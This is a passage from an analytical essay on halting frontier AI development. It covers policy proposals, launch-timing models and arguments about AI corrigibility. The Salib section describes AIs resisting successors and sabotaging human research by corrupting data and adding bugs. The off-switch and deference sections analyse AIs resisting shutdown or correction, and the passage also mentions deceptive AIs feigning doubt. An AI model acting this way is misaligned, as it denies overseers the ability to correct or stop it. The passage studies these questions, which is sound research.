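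The inputs to this calculation are judgements. The 75% risk and the 18 months of development come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the risk to fall to 40%, which is also the project's guess. The paper notes that nobody has measured this productivity. It also notes that other forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover this century at 25%, and that surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk of catastrophe at 5–10%.

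Gan's main scenario also assumes that safety knowledge gained from weaker AIs works just as well on stronger ones. Yudkowsky worries about the first critical try largely because it might not. The 8% covers only the period up to an AI that surpasses top human experts, on the assumption that such an AI can help align its successors. The risk from launching a superintelligence is additional.

### The politics of slowing down

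Support for slowing down has grown inside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also shaken by the Hugging Face hack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

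Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work in their offices. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, so development would continue, but people would have more time to inspect each new model.

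Some critics distrust a plan that comes from the head of a leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before an earlier call, in June, for a slowdown. A company can be sincere about a danger and also benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. Its motives would matter less if the inspectors were independent of it.

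Others disagree about when to begin. IFP, an American think tank, would have companies shift resources towards safety or practical applications only if automated AI research crossed a specified danger threshold. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked companies to agree immediately on a common pace.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither has become law, and an American law would not stop a Chinese company.

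American and Chinese leaders have begun to talk about AI, but not about a halt. After a summit in September, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders had agreed to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the name does not show that the talks will focus on superintelligence.

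When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has announced a limit on training or let the other inspect its data centres. Regular talks could help build the trust that a moratorium needs, but they have not yet produced a delay.

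### Months, years and decades

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed plan between a brief slowdown and MIRI's treaty. Its scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China make an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume five years later. Inspectors count the chips, and researchers work openly so that each country can check what the other is doing.

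| Proposal | Time it might buy |
|---|---|
| Amodei's wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | 60–90 days each time |
| The United States halts alone | About six months according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, or a year according to the AI Futures Project |
| Gan's main example of an agreement | 19 months |
| The AI Futures Project's agreement between the United States and China | About ten years, including a five-year pause |
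| MIRI's treaty | Potentially decades |

Gan's clock suggests that even the five-year pause would be difficult. Even if monitoring cost half as much, a cheat's catch-up time would fall below the safe level well before the five years ended, unless the countries also limited their computing power or found still cheaper ways to monitor each other. The AI Futures Project recognises part of this problem. It warns that chips left idle during an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction".

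Only MIRI's treaty is meant to provide as long a wait as a pivotal act is supposed to, and its drafters say that the political will for it doesn't exist. But no company has shown that it could impose a decades-long halt either. Governments could at least begin with small steps, such as sharing information and counting chips, though they would have more chips to find the longer they waited. They could then extend the agreement as they learned to trust each other.

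The value of a short delay depends mainly on how hard alignment is. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a one-year delay could prevent most of the danger. MIRI's team expects much less from another year because it thinks the field has made little progress so far. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. This is most plausible if governments use the time to prepare a longer agreement. If the year ended with the same companies racing on faster chips, everyone could have less time to react than before.

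## Would those in control actually wait?

Even if a halt works and no rival project is left, whoever decides when the wait ends might launch too early. The decision could belong to a powerful AI or to the people it obeys. An AI might also refuse to let the wait end.

### Why an AI might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a smarter AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. High ability is compatible with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, a capable AI has reason to protect itself and gather resources. Nobody, human or AI, knows how to make sure that it has the right goal. Salib therefore disagrees with the many accounts of AI risk which assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so at once because greater abilities help with almost any goal.

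Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on. The first AI tries to disable it and loses.

Copying its goal into the successor may not protect the first AI. If the goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, the successor will want to maximise the number the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects many AIs to have such goals, because developers usually reward an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere in the world.

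Training both AIs on the same reward doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI can learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward in training. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and there were always more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it couldn't use. The first paper clip AI might have learned to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but by the first AI's values the metal would be wasted. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among the billions of numbers in its network, which human researchers can't do reliably.

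Whether an AI holds back therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks an AI will most likely recognise the danger first and learn to align a successor last, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AIs, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off there for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

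There was no sign of this by September 2026, when Amodei described progress as drastically fast. But people were directing the work, so that was poor evidence of what AIs would do if they could choose.

If Salib is right, an AI in charge of the waiting period would be patient and might even impose a halt on its own. He suggests that a few AIs could sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs and damaging hardware. They might do this partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

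However, the AI would be protecting its own goals, so it would build a successor once it was sure that the successor shared them. If those goals were wrong, the wait would end with a stronger AI with the same wrong goals, and until then the first AI would have a reason to stop people from building an aligned one.

### Ways around the fear

Several readers objected that an AI can become more powerful without creating a new mind. It could run on faster chips, copy itself or train narrow programs to use as tools, and its goals might not change.

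Salib accepts that better hardware is less risky for the AI. He replies that people might notice if an AI started building a chip factory, and that speed alone could change what a mind wants. A human brain running thousands of times faster than normal would find the physical world almost frozen and might take up different pursuits. The second reply is speculative. The first is weak once a halt has succeeded, because an AI that has taken control of the world's data centres doesn't need to build a factory, and the people who might have objected can no longer stop it.

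Copies are riskier if each one wants to make its own paper clips. Salib adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often do things their members don't want. But an AI could reduce this risk by having each copy delete itself after finishing a task.

Another objection is that a simple goal may be easier to pass on than a complicated one. An AI that only wanted paper clips might be able to prove that its successor wanted them too, while an AI that cared about everything people value would have much more to check. Fear that a successor would have different goals would then hold back aligned AIs more than misaligned ones, which is the opposite of what people need. This isn't certain, because the hard part may be getting any chosen goal into a successor, however simple.

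An AI might also take the risk because it expected waiting to be worse. Suppose it thinks a successor has a 30% chance of sharing its goals, but that its operators have a 90% chance of replacing it with an AI that doesn't share them. Building the successor gives it a 30% chance of achieving its goals, while doing nothing gives it only 10%. A halt would remove the threat from rival AIs, but its operators could still replace it.

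Finally, people may order AI to be improved anyway. Salib warns that humans could waste the opportunity by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. An obedient AI would help them, no matter how dangerous it thought the successor would be. An AI that refused would be out of their control, and they might not know whether it was protecting them or itself.

### Why an AI's confidence proves little

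An AI could be cautious about its own alignment as well as its successor's. It might tell its makers that it wasn't sure it had understood them, and advise them to wait. Such a warning would be very useful if misaligned AIs had these doubts more often than aligned ones.

But an AI with slightly wrong goals may find no fault in its plans. The metal-bending AI could review them for a thousand years and still find them excellent, because it would judge them by how much metal they bent. More time to think would make it better at pursuing its goals without bringing those goals closer to what its makers wanted. A deceptive AI would be worse, since it could express as much doubt or confidence as its makers hoped to hear.

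Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that their AI is aligned. They ask it whether it is ready to act without supervision. An aligned AI would say yes 95% of the time, and a misaligned one 90% of the time. If it says yes, the chance that it is aligned rises only to

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%.

The makers may learn more from testing the AI's behaviour than from its opinion of itself. They would be safer still if the AI let them stop it even when it thought it was right.

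### The off-switch game

One proposal is to make the AI uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan and can carry it out immediately, propose it and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The human can't write down everything she wants, but she can tell whether this plan is good for her.

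Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Its expected results are:

- **act immediately:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4;
- **switch itself off:** 0;
- **ask and wait:** 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad.

The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to the human and E is an average over the robot's beliefs, it gains

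E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

by waiting for a human who never makes mistakes. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. The result depends on the human's reasons for pressing the switch. If she pressed it at random, the robot would learn nothing from her decision and would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

Real people are neither perfect nor random. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, the robot will tolerate fewer mistakes the more confident it is:

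| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Highest rate of human error at which it still waits |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the toddler an off switch, because the car has the right destination and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. A superintelligence might similarly see its operators as poor judges of when to switch it off.

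Designers can't make the AI as uncertain as possible about what people want, because an AI that has no idea what people want can't come up with useful plans. This loss of usefulness is greater if the AI has many plans to choose from. Designers who want a more useful AI will therefore be tempted to make it more confident about what people want, which makes it harder to stop.

Later work has found further limits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are only partly rational, an AI won't preserve its off switch unless it is uncertain about what they want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that even an aligned AI may resist shutdown if it knows something its operators don't. A superintelligence would almost always be in that position. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Carey found that an AI may also resist correction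 if it starts with false beliefs about people's values or rationality. For example, if it believes that people mostly press off switches in a panic, it will mistake a carefully considered shutdown for panic.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty to make it defer to humans.

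Suppose an AI has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities, and expects these results:

| What the AI could do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two | 40 |
| Shut down and let people pursue what they want | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which is right, then pursue that | 95 |

The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise, as in the off-switch game, but it prefers the third option to both. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that expects to stop deferring later has a reason to resist shutdown now, because shutdown would prevent it from ever using what it learned.

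This would be harmless if the AI eventually reached the right answer, and its makers could then let it improve itself at any speed. Yudkowsky worries that nobody knows how to design an AI that would get there, even if it could study people without limit. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. It might listen carefully to everyone's views about blue and green, but if people said they didn't want any paperclips, it would learn nothing about their favourite colour, the only thing it was uncertain about.

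A designer couldn't keep the AI deferential by making it believe that it can't learn any more by watching people. The AI defers because it thinks people's actions reflect what is really valuable, which also means it can learn from them. If it stopped thinking that, it would have no reason to let people decide.

Some defenders of the approach reply that it is unreasonable to want an AI to defer forever. They argue that if it has studied people thoroughly and understands their values better than they do, human corrections will only make things worse. That is fair if the AI's way of learning is sound, but people want to keep an off switch mainly in case it is flawed.

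The three-step plan needs deference only until the launch, so ten years of deference would be valuable even if it then ended. But a fast AI might learn everything it expected to learn about people in a few days and then stop deferring. Its makers could give it less reason to resist by promising to pause it rather than replace it, but they could hardly promise that while waiting to find out whether it should be replaced.

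### AIs that make their successors more trustworthy

*The Veto Variable* also describes a more hopeful idea from Christiano. If developers reward an AI for accepting correction and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, its willingness to accept correction might become self-sustaining, because an AI that mostly accepts correction would help people find and fix the cases in which it doesn't.

In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applied a broader version of this idea to the question of when people should let AIs take over the work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over nearly all the work of developing and aligning new AIs, dealing with outside threats and deciding strategy. It hopes that the first AIs could be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are good enough to make the next ones more aligned, wiser and more competent.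 They wouldn't have to be perfect, but they would have to:

- accept correction from a chosen group of people, and not seek power for themselves;
- do honest, careful work even on philosophical and strategic questions where people can't check the answers;
- deal with threats from outside;
- judge when it is safe to build something more capable.

The total risk could be much lower inside the basin than outside it. Suppose the first handover has a 1% chance of going badly wrong. If each generation halves the risk for the next, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow. If each generation doubles it, the total passes 50% by the sixth.

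Redwood Research guesses that AIs with a good start would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside threats. This estimate assumes that people have already made sure the first AIs aren't scheming (secretly working against their makers), and Redwood admits that this is a large part of the difficulty. Redwood also isn't certain that the basin exists, and would much prefer to have more time.

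A successful halt would provide that time. Redwood Research thinks the extra work needed to keep AIs trustworthy could be negligible, or ten times the work of making them more capable. In a race, there might not be time for that much extra work. After a halt, the AIs could do it without falling behind anyone.

How the other projects are halted matters, however. Redwood Research would rather hand over to AIs no smarter than top human experts, because they are easier to check and less likely to scheme. These AIs might still think more than 30 times as fast as people. An AI that could shut down every project on Earth would probably be far more capable, so people would have to trust AIs well beyond the level at which Redwood Research wants to hand over. If governments stopped the other projects by agreement, people could start by handing over to the weaker AIs.

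### When people are in a hurry anyway

Redwood Research wants people to keep control of the most important long-term decisions. But those people might not wait, even if AIs obeyed them perfectly. Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, argues that people with no rivals left may still be racing each other. He calls the resulting pressure to launch "internal time pressure".

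Suppose an obedient AI has stopped every other project and will launch a superintelligence if two thirds of the world's voters agree. Now 70% of voters support a particular alignment target, the goal or procedure they would give the superintelligence. Support is falling by one percentage point a year because younger people have different values. In a little over three years, the supporters will no longer have enough votes to launch it.

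An immediate launch has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a launch after forty more years of research has a 98% chance. By then, the present majority will have shrunk to 30%, and the other side, with 70%, will choose the target. If the present majority thinks the other side's target is half as good as its own, it values waiting at 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 and launching now at 0.80. It would prefer to wait only if it thought the other target was at least 82% as good as its own. Its best plan may be to launch just before the three years are up. Nobody in this example is reckless or misinformed, and each side would wait longer if it could be sure of keeping its influence.

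*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, which Cederborg wrote with Chi Nguyen, describes other sources of pressure. If governments that are normally adversaries controlled the AI together and expected their coalition to collapse, they might launch it while they could still agree. An approaching election in one member country could have the same effect, and a leader might want to settle the matter before leaving office. People whom a superintelligence might have saved would also die during each year of delay, so some voters would have a personal reason to hurry.

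The limited AI's success could also make people overconfident. If it always let its operators correct it, they might assume the same method would work on a superintelligence. They might then launch one with a doubtful target because they expected to fix it afterwards.

The governments could reduce the pressure to launch early by promising every group a fixed share of influence, regardless of the launch date. A majority would then lose less by waiting. But the promise would settle part of the alignment target before anyone had studied it properly. Cederborg and Nguyen see a similar problem in telling an AI to shut down all "bad" AI projects, because the AI's makers have to decide beforehand what counts as bad.

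### The most advanced minds in the room

In Cederborg's main example, people make the decision under very favorable conditions. A project has produced several generations of people with enhanced minds. A limited AI uploads them, ends all outside competition and keeps them calm and sane for as long as they like. It also guarantees that any superintelligence they launch will have the target they choose. They can launch by majority vote, and a majority can also take away the vote of anyone the enhancement has harmed.

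The newest generation realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its vote. If they don't, they will probably create yet another generation with values of its own. The newest generation can protect what it cares about only by launching soon, while it still has a say in the details. It is also likely to be the most persuasive group, and it could honestly warn that further enhancement might produce minds with alien values, since this has already happened.

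The others might not find the flaws in a target in time, even though they were clever enough to build the limited AI. Cederborg compares them to engineers whose skill can put a man on the moon but doesn't qualify them to predict how the project will change society.

Cederborg's evidence that flaws can go unnoticed comes from a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. In this version, delegates representing everyone's improved wishes negotiate in a parliament. The rules turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and the most influence to those who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible. He thinks the result would be far worse than extinction. The problem went unnoticed for years even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

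Bostrom originally proposed the parliament for one person who was unsure which ethical theory was right. Ethical theories rarely require other theories to suffer, so the rules did no harm in that case. Among billions of people, some do want others to suffer. The parliament looked like a reasonable target until somebody asked who would benefit from its rules. We can't infer from this example how often enhanced researchers would miss such a flaw.

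### A halt that saves everyone and leaves no time

Cederborg dropped the term "pivotal act" from his title because of a dispute over whether such an AI performs one. Yudkowsky's definition covers only very good events, and it isn't clear that the arrival of the AI in the example is good. The AI saves the researchers from competition, but it may also help them launch something worse than extinction.

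He then offered a second example in which the benefit is obvious. Dave, perhaps with permission from the UN Security Council, launches an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised AI projects. Without Dave's AI, another AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. Dave's AI also ensures that the next superintelligence will have the target people choose, but internal time pressure forces them to choose very quickly.

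By this time, researchers have developed many good targets, and only one still has an unnoticed flaw. The flawed target represents each person's wishes as scores for possible outcomes, rescales them so that everyone's scores vary by the same amount, and maximises the total. In Cederborg's example, this leads to a successor that gently reduces both suffering and the number of people. Most people enjoy centuries of very pleasant life. After friendly conversations with the AI, few choose to live for thousands of years, and humanity dies out within a few dozen generations, by which time nobody minds.

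As a final precaution, the designers have added a "last judge" who can veto the launch. The judge is an idealised human mind that the AI works out by a separate method, in case the main one is faulty. But the separate method produces a very anxious mind that hates to object to anything. It sees a future in which nobody suffers and almost everyone is happy, so it doesn't veto the launch.

Cederborg assumes that the scoring rule would have this result, so the example isn't evidence against that rule. It is meant to show that an act can save humanity from near-certain extinction but leave people too little time to choose well. Dave's AI still performs a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's definition.

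### Looking for flaws before the halt

Cederborg accepts that each detail he adds makes a story less likely, but says one plausible story is enough to refute the claim that people can safely put off studying alignment targets until after a halt. One is enough if "safely" means without any risk, but the detailed stories don't show that the risk is large. The best reason to think it might be large is how common elections, fragile coalitions and limited terms of office are.

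He and Nguyen want researchers to start looking for flaws in proposed targets now. This work would be useful even if they didn't find a good target. People are much less likely to adopt the parliament's rules now that they know about the flaw in them. A shrinking majority might also hesitate if somebody could explain exactly how its favourite target would lead to disaster.

Charbel-Raphaël, another participant in these discussions, objected that nobody should ever create an AI that acts on its own judgement without limit. Cederborg replies in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that this is mostly irrelevant, because somebody may create one anyway. The reply is convincing for the three-step plan, which is supposed to end with a launch. People who intended never to launch would have no deadline for choosing an alignment target, but they would still have to stop every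 later majority from deciding to launch.

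## How should the cost of waiting be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Even after a successful halt, each year of waiting may give alignment research time to make the launch safer, but it also brings another chance of a war, a plague or another disaster that ruins the future before anyone launches. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish transition risk, which comes from moving to a new technology, from state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation.

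In 2021, Binder published a model of when to launch superintelligence that trades off the cost of waiting against the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls it "minimalist". It optimises only for the chance that humanity reaches a good long-run future, so it leaves out how long people live and how rich they are in the meantime.

### When another year stops paying

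Let the risk at launch, *P*, be the chance that a launch today would end in irreversible catastrophe. Let the background hazard, *m*, be the yearly chance of losing the future to something else while people wait.

Suppose *P*, the chance of a bad launch, is 20%, and another year of research would cut it to 18%. The chance of a good launch would rise from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. If the background hazard for that year is also 2.5%, waiting gains about as much as it loses. If the hazard is only 0.1%, waiting is well worth it.

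More generally, the chance of a good outcome from launching after *t* years is the chance of surviving the wait times the chance of a good launch:

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

This is highest when

(yearly fall in *P*) / (1 − *P*) = *m*.

As long as the left side is bigger than *m*, people should keep waiting. If *P* falls at a constant proportional rate *k*, its yearly fall is *kP*, and the best moment to launch comes when

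*P* = *m* / (*k* + *m*).

If *P* is already lower than this, they should launch immediately.

The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They all start from a 20% risk, so an immediate launch would have an 80% chance of a good outcome. The risk falls by 10% a year, which makes *k* about 0.105.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
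| 2.5% | About 5 months | 19% | 80.0% |
| 0.1% | About 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| One in a million | About 94 years | About one in 100,000 | 99.99% |

Waiting for near certainty can be rational, but only if waiting is very safe. Each time the hazard of waiting falls tenfold, the acceptable risk from acting also falls roughly tenfold, and the best wait grows by about 22 years.

People don't have to find the exact best date to launch. With a hazard of 0.1%, launching after 20 years gives a 95.6% chance of a good outcome, and launching after 40 years gives 95.8%. Both are within a percentage point of the best possible result, while launching immediately is 16 points below it.

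### What a halt changes

Before a halt, most of the background hazard may come from rival AI projects. Suppose a careful project thinks that each year there is a 2.4% chance that a rival launches a disastrous superintelligence and a 0.1% chance of losing the future in some other way. The project should launch after five months, at a risk of 19%. If somebody stops the rivals, the same project should wait 29 years. The halt makes waiting safer without changing the risk of launching on any given day, and research during the longer wait lowers the risk at launch.

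In this example the halt raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%, so it is worth attempting only if the attempt itself has less than about a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The best wait is also shorter if the halt is imperfectly enforced. If enforcement has a 1% chance of failing each year, and one failure in five leads to catastrophe, the annual hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The best wait then drops from 29 years to 19, and the acceptable risk rises to 2.8%.

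The people in charge may use a value of *m* that is wrong for humanity. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies may treat its own survival as what is at stake. It would then launch after about eight years, at a risk of 8.7%. If humanity's hazard is really 0.1% a year, launching then lowers the chance of a good outcome from 96% to 91%. Internal time pressure has a similar effect, since a majority that is losing influence has its own reason to think waiting is dangerous.

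### If safety research stalls

The other important number is how quickly the risk at launch falls, which is as uncertain here as it was in Gan's calculations. With a hazard of 0.1% and a starting risk of 20%, the rule gives very different answers for different rates of progress:

- if the risk halves every year, launch after 7 years at a risk of 0.14%;
- if it falls by 10% a year, launch after 29 years at 0.9%;
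- if it falls by 2% a year, launch after 72 years at 4.7%.

Progress might also slow down as researchers run out of problems they can solve without building a superintelligence. If the risk falls towards 5% but never goes below it, no amount of waiting would bring near certainty. The best wait would then be 27 years, and people would launch at a risk of 5.9%.

Under the rule, people should launch at once if progress stops completely, however dangerous the launch is, because another year of waiting would add background risk without making the launch safer. This follows from the assumption that humanity needs a superintelligence to have a good long-run future. Any constant hazard eventually destroys a world that never launches, so even a 1% chance of success looks better than waiting. But if the hazard is one in a million a year, humanity can expect to last about a million years without a superintelligence.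 Few people would give that up for a 1% chance of something better. The rule is a poor guide when alignment research has stalled and waiting is very safe.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument for patience, but it starts by arguing for haste, because stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

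Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of them. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, if the usable future lasts a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of it.

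This is the most demanding form of the impersonal view, because it counts everyone who might ever live. It doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, knowledge or good character can reach the same conclusion if they think that it's better for more people to have these things and that it doesn't matter much when they have them.

Delay has a further cost because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies beyond our reach. The region we can still reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year annually, so we lose roughly three galaxies each year. But Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that this is no reason to hurry, because the relative loss is only "about one part in five billion" a year. At that rate, losing 1% would take about 50 million years. As an addition to the background hazard, this yearly loss is 5,000 times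 smaller than a hazard of one in a million.

However, the ten million years are not a recommended waiting time, because Bostrom's comparison leaves out the disasters that might happen during the delay. With a hazard of one in a million a year, the accumulated risk reaches one percentage point in about 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving ten million years is less than one in 20,000. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the risk reaches one percentage point in ten years, and with 2.5%, in about five months. The main drawback of waiting is the danger of never reaching the stars, and the wasted starlight hardly matters.

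### How dangerous is the wait?

A halt could not plausibly reduce the yearly risk of extinction below the natural rate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate this rate from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a million. With a yearly chance of 1 in 87,000, it would be about one in ten. They therefore consider rates above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible and those above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which suggests a yearly rate below 1 in 870,000.

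One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so a long history might just show that our ancestors were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because a species in a very dangerous world would usually have to become intelligent quickly, before it died out, and would therefore see a short history. The bias is severe only if intelligence needs a fixed and very long time to develop, which they find implausible.

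If natural disasters were the only danger, the best wait in the earlier example would be between 54 years, for an annual hazard of 1 in 14,000, and 93 years, for 1 in 870,000. But our ancestors had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is not evidence about those risks. *High risk, low reward*, philosopher David Thorstad's critique of the case for reducing existential risk, cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.23% a year over 80 years. The estimate includes the risk from AI, which a successful halt would reduce, but the risk from engineered pandemics and other new weapons would remain. Bostrom notes in his timing paper that technologies other than AI may well increase the background risk.

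People should launch earlier if they expect the hazard to rise. Suppose they start with a hazard of 0.1% but know that in 15 years a new kind of weapon will raise it to 1%. By then the risk at launch will have fallen to 4.1%, which is too high to accept when the hazard is 0.1% but acceptable when it is 1%. They should launch when the weapon arrives, 14 years earlier than they otherwise would. They could also try to stop the weapon, as they stopped the other AI projects.

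The halt creates new dangers. The AI that enforces it might have a flaw that shows up only after years of use, a thief might steal it, or its operators might use it for their own ends. A treaty-based halt avoids these dangers but is more likely to break down. A 0.1% yearly chance that the controlling AI fails disastrously is a thousand times the hazard in the one-in-a-million case and is enough to cut the wait from 94 years to about 29.

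War is another danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of it for extra alignment work. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume that China wouldn't start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The risk of war might last throughout the waiting period, since a country that had lost its AI projects could spend decades looking for a way to escape the halt.

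Most wars would not end the human future, so only part of the risk of war belongs in *m*. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. If there is a 1% chance of a great war each year, and one in ten of those wars would ruin the future, war contributes 0.1%. A war might ruin the future indirectly, for instance by breaking the halt and starting a new AI race.

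People could also lose a good future without anyone dying. Rendall and colleagues take seriously Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could allow lasting totalitarian rule, but add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) expresses a similar worry about putting humanity under the control of an AI or a small unelected group, even if everybody were materially well off. The longer a few people control the only powerful AI, the more time they have to replace officials, shape education and make their own values permanent. If this has a 0.2% chance of happening each year and would destroy half the value of the future, it adds another 0.1 percentage points to the annual hazard.

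But this danger can also be a reason to wait. If the same rulers choose what the superintelligence should do, an early launch could immediately make their values permanent. The danger then belongs in *P* as well as *m*, and waiting helps if people use the time to share power more widely.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about the long run. He argues that as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his model, existential risk may rise for several centuries but eventually falls towards zero. *High risk, low reward* treats this as one of the best arguments that humanity will become safe, but doubts it for three reasons. Most of the danger comes from new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth can also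 deflect them towards it. And each country would prefer that others pay for safety. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument gives little help to people planning to wait thirty years, because risk could still be rising then.

### Counting wealth and health

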